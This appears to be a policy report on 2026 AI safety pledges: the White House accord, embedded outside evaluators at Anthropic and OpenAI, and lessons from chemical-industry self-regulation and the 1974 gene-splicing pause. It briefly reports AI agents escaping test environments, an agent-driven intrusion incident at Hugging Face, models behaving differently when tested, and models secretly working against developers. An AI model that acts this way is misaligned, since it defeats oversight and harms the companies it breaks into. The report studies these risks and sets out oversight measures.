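The companies also asked for antitrust protection. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and an agreement to delay new models could look like one, even if the motive is safety. A company can lawfully pause by itself, but it takes a legal risk if it tells a rival it will pause if the rival does. The law may therefore discourage conditional promises, which are the most useful form of pledge.

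Any such protection would need support from officials who have been wary of the companies' motives. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

OpenAI has since proposed a shared measure for deciding when companies should stop. It wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and it suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). As a first step, OpenAI published its own models' perplexity figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. At the first threshold, permission to continue would depend mainly on whether people can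 still monitor the model.

A common number would help firms tell when a rival had exceeded a limit, which the frameworks' vague thresholds rarely allow. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into units, so companies would have to agree on a procedure and let someone check the results. In its proposal, OpenAI also leaves the level of the limits undecided and acknowledges that interpreting them will need judgement.

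### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued on 29 September that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three general reasons for the same conclusion. A model can do serious harm while a company uses it internally, long before its public release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can assess those by testing the model alone. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently.

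An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period, with access to systems that employees use. This could provide some of the verification that earlier pledges lacked. Its value depends on what the evaluator can see and whether it can publish its findings, and companies have reasons to restrict both.

On 22 September, ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its preferred terms for outside assessments. They listed four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is standard in computer security, where early publication of a flaw can help attackers. The delay also gives a company time to prepare its response to an embarrassing finding.

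### The accord of 29 September

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.

The text fits on a single page. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

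1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
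4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Under the accord, a company should have an alarm that detects when an agent leaves its test environment and reaches the open internet. An internal team should test the alarm, then an outside evaluator. If the alarm fails, the board committee should learn of it and make sure managers repair it. Nobody is obliged to tell the public or the government at any stage.

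The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. They set no deadline for creating the four layers and no penalty for failing to, and they did not promise to publish audits. They did not commit to pausing training in any circumstances, although two of them had just paused it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor, so each company chooses its own, and that it specifies no testing method.

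The differences from the 2023 White House commitments are considerable:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Testing | Inside and outside testers attack covered models | The company monitors models during training and deployment |
| Hacking | Test models for the ability | Ensure that models do not hack in unintended ways |
| Outside check on the company's controls | None | Independent auditor or evaluator |
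| Internal oversight | Programme to detect insider threats | Checking team and independent board committee |
| Public reports | One with each significant new model | None |
| Model weights | Protect the weights of unreleased models | No specific promise |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes | No promise |
| Work with rivals | Share information about dangers, including with governments | Meet regularly to set standards |
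| Marking AI media, research on societal risks, AI for social problems | Three promises | No promises |
| End point | Regulation on substantially the same issues | None; the text allows that codifying the steps may make sense |
| Deadline or penalty | None | None |

The accord covers more of a company's work than the 2023 text did. It applies to training, where several of the year's incidents began, and includes a check on whether safety procedures work.

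The accord, however, gives outsiders less evidence of compliance. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories because the companies had promised to publish reports. A company could keep every promise in the accord without publishing anything, so outsiders might not be able to tell it from a company that ignored the accord.

### Who signed, and what pressure they faced

Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Palantir's Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had also published safety frameworks after Seoul, so they almost certainly considered the subject relevant to them. The non-signers' reasons are not public, and they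 may not have been asked to sign.

xAI moved in the other direction. It had not joined the White House commitments in 2023, but it signed in 2026. With xAI, the accord includes five of the leading American model developers, plus the main supplier of their chips. That helps with coordination, since each of the five can now point to a promise made by its closest rivals. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers are outside it.

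Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, and the companies said they were committed either way. Opponents have blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. The companies that signed in 2026, unlike those that signed in 2023, faced a president who had repeatedly rejected broad new federal rules, so they had less reason to expect a law if they did nothing.

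After the June export controls and the start of the FTC's inquiry, they still had reason to worry about the government. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing.

The accord may acquire some legal weight without a statute. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. Courts in negligence cases ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, so someone suing a developer that had no outside auditor could point out that six leading companies had called outside audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The court would not have to accept that standard, but the developer would have to explain why it had not met it.

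### The government's follow-up

Unlike the Biden administration in 2023, the Trump administration assigned officials to follow up on the companies' promises, at least for a time. On 4 October the president announced a federal task force on AI, chaired by Clayton with help from officials including Ferguson. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force set up a working group on implementing the accord, led by Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Clayton said the task force had agreed "a protocol and a path" for making sure companies carried out the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

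The administration established the task force for only 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. Its other assignments may matter as much for verification. Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to develop ways for laboratories to give the government early warnings and regular notice of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The accord doesn't ask companies to report incidents to anyone outside the company. If the task force sets up a reporting channel, officials would learn of some failures even when the company's auditor publishes nothing.

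### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its arrangements for independent evaluators on 15 October, 16 days after the signing. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the company's own September promise and the accord. Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's, and is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Hugging Face was in early discussions about becoming an evaluator.

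Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR may publish its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms appear in NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

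SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic puts evaluators in three tiers, with SecureBio in the first and METR in the third. Evaluators in the second tier can publish without approval but receive less access than METR does.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, which experts quoted in the coverage see as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

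### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their arrangements are all narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees it can interview |
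| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for alignment after initial training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had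 proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Apollo's publication terms are stricter about what employees say than about what the assessors find themselves. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain limits as an essential part of the agreement. It should at least let readers know where OpenAI restricted what Apollo could report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

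OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors could ask to speak to people who had not been approved. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four assessments as credible work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily, but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI tied them to the White House accord without mentioning that promise. He thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord, which calls only for an independent assessment of whether controls work and sets no minimum level of access. OpenAI had made a demanding promise alone, then signed a weaker one with its rivals and measured itself against that. A common standard can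 lead reluctant companies to do more, but it can also give a company that promised more an acceptable reason to do less.

Thezvi also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the announcement as a retreat. All three were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, and OpenAI apparently fired them over information shared during outside safety work. They have a grievance against the company, but the firings could make current employees more cautious with assessors even where the rules let them talk.

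Assessors need time and staff as well as access. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people working for four months can do far more, but the systems they examine will produce records faster than any team can read them.

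### The other signatories

Anthropic and OpenAI had named outside evaluators by late November, as both had promised to do before the accord existed. The accord may have affected the timing, and it gave OpenAI something to cite, but the idea and the first commitments came from the companies.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI would be a better test because none of them had joined the September promises on evaluators, although Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. It is unclear whether these four have appointed auditors under the accord, or whether any of the six has designated the independent board committee. A company whose board already had a safety committee might count that committee as the fourth layer without changing anything. The signatories never agreed to announce either step, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has complied.

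## Longer records elsewhere: chemical safety, self-policing and the gene-splicing moratorium

The AI pledges are only a few years old, and nobody has measured how much signing them changed what companies did. Older pledges in other fields are easier to evaluate. US chemical companies promised in 1989 to run cleaner and safer plants, and economists have since compared emissions and accidents at thousands of plants inside and outside the programme. Other American factories promised regulators that they would police themselves. In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own gene-splicing experiments, although nobody had threatened to punish them for continuing.

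### Responsible Care

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that people living away from the plants did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company could hurt the careful ones. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls more on the industry as a whole than on the firm at fault, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

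In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme resembled today's AI safety frameworks. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had expelled nobody.

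Researchers could still check what happened, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports of toxic emissions from individual plants since 1987. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

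The companies that belonged to the programme in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members, but they also polluted more than expected for their size and line of business. After that, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in a company's yearly change. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were fairly confident that membership had not sped up improvement, but cautious about claiming that it had done harm.

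They also compared the years before and after 1990. Companies outside the programme increased their yearly rate of emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, and members by about 2. At the plant level, the increase was about 6 points for members and 13 for others. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report large improvements that the programme may not have caused. Lenox attributed the clean-up mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

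The slow progress may have other explanations. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did. Members would then have looked dirtier in 1990 than they really were and had fewer easy cuts left to make.

### Did joining make plants dirtier?

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised further objections in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Companies choose whether to join, and whatever leads them to join may also affect their pollution. The test that allowed for fixed differences between plants relied on the few plants that changed status during the period. It also used plants' own reports of changes in output, which were unreliable because a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

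Because companies choose whether to join, the two economists looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care. Its membership would also cover its plant in Louisiana, where nothing else has changed. If emissions in Louisiana then move differently from those at similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause.

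This assumes that Dow learns nothing in New Jersey that makes the Louisiana plant cheaper to clean. If it did learn something, the method would make the programme look better than it was. Even so, the economists found no reduction on average in the first version of their study, which covered 2,735 plants, and in some calculations members' plants polluted 7 to 9 percent more for their size. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, about as much as pollution in their sample fell on average over four years. Because the estimate changed a lot between versions, the finding that members' pollution did not fall is more secure than any figure for how much it rose.

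King and Lenox had suggested that a pledge could make matters worse, because a member that can point to the programme when neighbours, customers or courts ask about its record may feel less pressure to improve. They called this a "smoke screen", which works only while outsiders can't easily judge each company's performance.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave only 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Even that reduction would avoid losses of $180 million a year.

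The difference may come from who is harmed. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly affect its neighbours. A company that already wants to prevent explosions can use a trade association's advice and shared practices. Advice does much less for a company that knows how to cut its emissions but doesn't want to pay for it.

### What happened when outsiders began to check

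The association required its members to get independent certification from 2005, with first audits due by the end of 2007. Economists could then compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

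| Study | Years | Plants | What it tested | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Membership, on emissions | No improvement; possibly slower progress |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 2,735, later 3,278 | Membership, on emissions | No reduction at first; later a 15.9% rise |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Membership, on accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
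| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Certification, on emissions | None discernible |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Certification, on accidents | None significant |

Both results are averages, and a small benefit could have gone undetected. But the audit criteria offer a simple explanation for them. In an early draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that certification required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them. It did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with such a system could pass even if its plants polluted heavily.

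Legal requirements had also grown. By 2002, according to the same draft, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Audits confirming that members met these requirements could not have changed much, because every plant had to meet them anyway.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice sent its own assessment to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plants and in one case ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored its peers could therefore temporarily lose its licence to operate. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less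 competition than the chemical industry, so nobody can tell how much of the institute's success came from the regulator.

King and Lenox hypothesized from the two cases that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each company is doing. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The certification studies support only part of this, because outside checks did not measurably help when auditors examined procedures and poor environmental results carried no penalty.

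### Promising regulators to police yourself

Chemical companies made their promise to a trade association. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had made a similar promise to the government. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, to examine when plants that committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance.

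Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their word.

Surveillance helps, as the repeated game would predict, and watching competitors reassures a plant that they are paying to comply too.

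The result on threats is harder to explain if firms respond only to expected costs. Short and Toffel think enforcement can strengthen or undermine an organization's own belief that it ought to comply. A manager who makes a promise to avoid a fine may do just enough to satisfy the official who made the threat. Regulators may also threaten mainly the plants they trust least, in which case the threat would be more a sign of a bad plant than a cause of bad conduct.

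Every plant in the study was already subject to a law with fines, and inspectors could act on violations they found, so the results don't show that penalties were unnecessary. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence. Their evidence favours steady inspection backed by law over a sudden demand for promises.

### The pause of 1974–75

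In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified bacterium could escape and spread disease. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They asked all researchers to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new drug resistance or toxicity and experiments that used DNA from animal tumour viruses. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they published the appeal in *Science* and the British journal *Nature*.

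In the letter, Berg and his colleagues admitted that scientists would have to delay, and might have to abandon, some worthwhile experiments. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach was discovered.

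The terms of the pause help explain why it held. It covered only two kinds of experiment, so researchers could carry on with the rest of their work. It was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards, and the organizers had already planned an international conference for that purpose. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about seven months after the letter appeared. A laboratory lost little by waiting, and it did not fall behind rivals that also waited.

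Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and the people who ran them knew one another. Biologists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and publishing one covered by the moratorium would have revealed the breach to the colleagues who reviewed their papers and grant applications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of this research, so a scientist who ignored the appeal also risked annoying a major funder, even though the letter threatened no penalty.

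There was little money to be made from gene splicing yet. Genentech, which pioneered commercial use of the technique, was founded only in 1976. But Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, during the pause. This did not violate the moratorium, because the letter had asked scientists only to delay certain experiments.

The participants at Asilomar agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. In 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded, who had to submit their plans for review and could lose their grants if they broke the rules. The agency relaxed the guidelines over the following years as scientists became less worried. The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money. Still, within two years of the letter, enforceable rules had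 replaced the voluntary pledge for most American academic researchers.

The episode is good evidence that coordination alone can produce real restraint for a few months, but much weaker evidence about longer pauses. The scientists who organized the moratorium used it to gain time to write rules, and they never had to test whether it would last three years.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Few organizations lead frontier AI, as was true of the nuclear industry and early gene-splicing. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, had 130 to 160 members, so any one company could easily leave the work to others. King and Lenox point out that a company as large as DuPont benefits so much from the industry's reputation that it may join and contribute its share whatever the others do. The same might be true of Google or OpenAI.

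But the chemical companies were protecting a reputation, and King and Lenox warn that an association can do that by changing public perception without fixing the underlying problem. The accident results suggest where AI companies might do better. Developers are themselves harmed when their agents break into other companies' computers, so they have their own reasons to learn from one another about containing agents. But if a model makes it slightly easier for a stranger to build a weapon, most of the expected harm falls on other people, so shared good practice is less likely to be enough.

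Commercial stakes are the biggest difference from 1974. A biologist who waited gave up a few months of publications, while OpenAI gave up a planned release in a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An AI pause would most resemble the biologists' moratorium if it covered a few specific activities, applied to all the leading developers and ended on a known date, by which the developers or a government had to produce rules. None of the 2026 pauses worked like this, because each company stopped on its own.

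Outsiders would also find it harder to catch an AI company that cheated. The company can train a model and use it internally for months without telling anyone. Unlike the biologists, it doesn't need to publish its work to benefit from it, and no law makes it report a standard measure of harm every year, as chemical plants must. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is now one of them.

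The outside auditors that the 2026 White House accord calls for could go further than chemical certification did, but only if they measure results as well as procedures. Useful figures would be the share of runs covered by monitors, the number of times an agent left its test environment, and how long staff took to notice. If companies published these figures in a common format, researchers could eventually compare firms that signed a pledge with firms that didn't.

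Government pressure on AI companies in 2026 has mostly been the kind that worked badly in Short and Toffel's study. For example, Anthropic pledged early access for government testers soon after officials imposed export controls on its models. If AI companies behave like the plants in that study, Anthropic is less likely to follow through than if it had volunteered under routine inspection. The comparison is loose, because officials can check a pledge of early access more easily than a factory's promise to police itself.

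Coordination is harder for AI developers because they compete across borders. American regulators could inspect the Clean Air Act plants and the nuclear companies as well as their domestic competitors. The biologists' pause extended to other countries, but the biologists there read the same journals and wanted the respect of the same colleagues. AI companies in the United States and China share some of that research culture, but their executives answer to different investors and governments. An American agency could audit every developer in California but would have no right to enter a data centre in Hangzhou, so it couldn't assure the American companies that their Chinese rivals were taking the same precautions.
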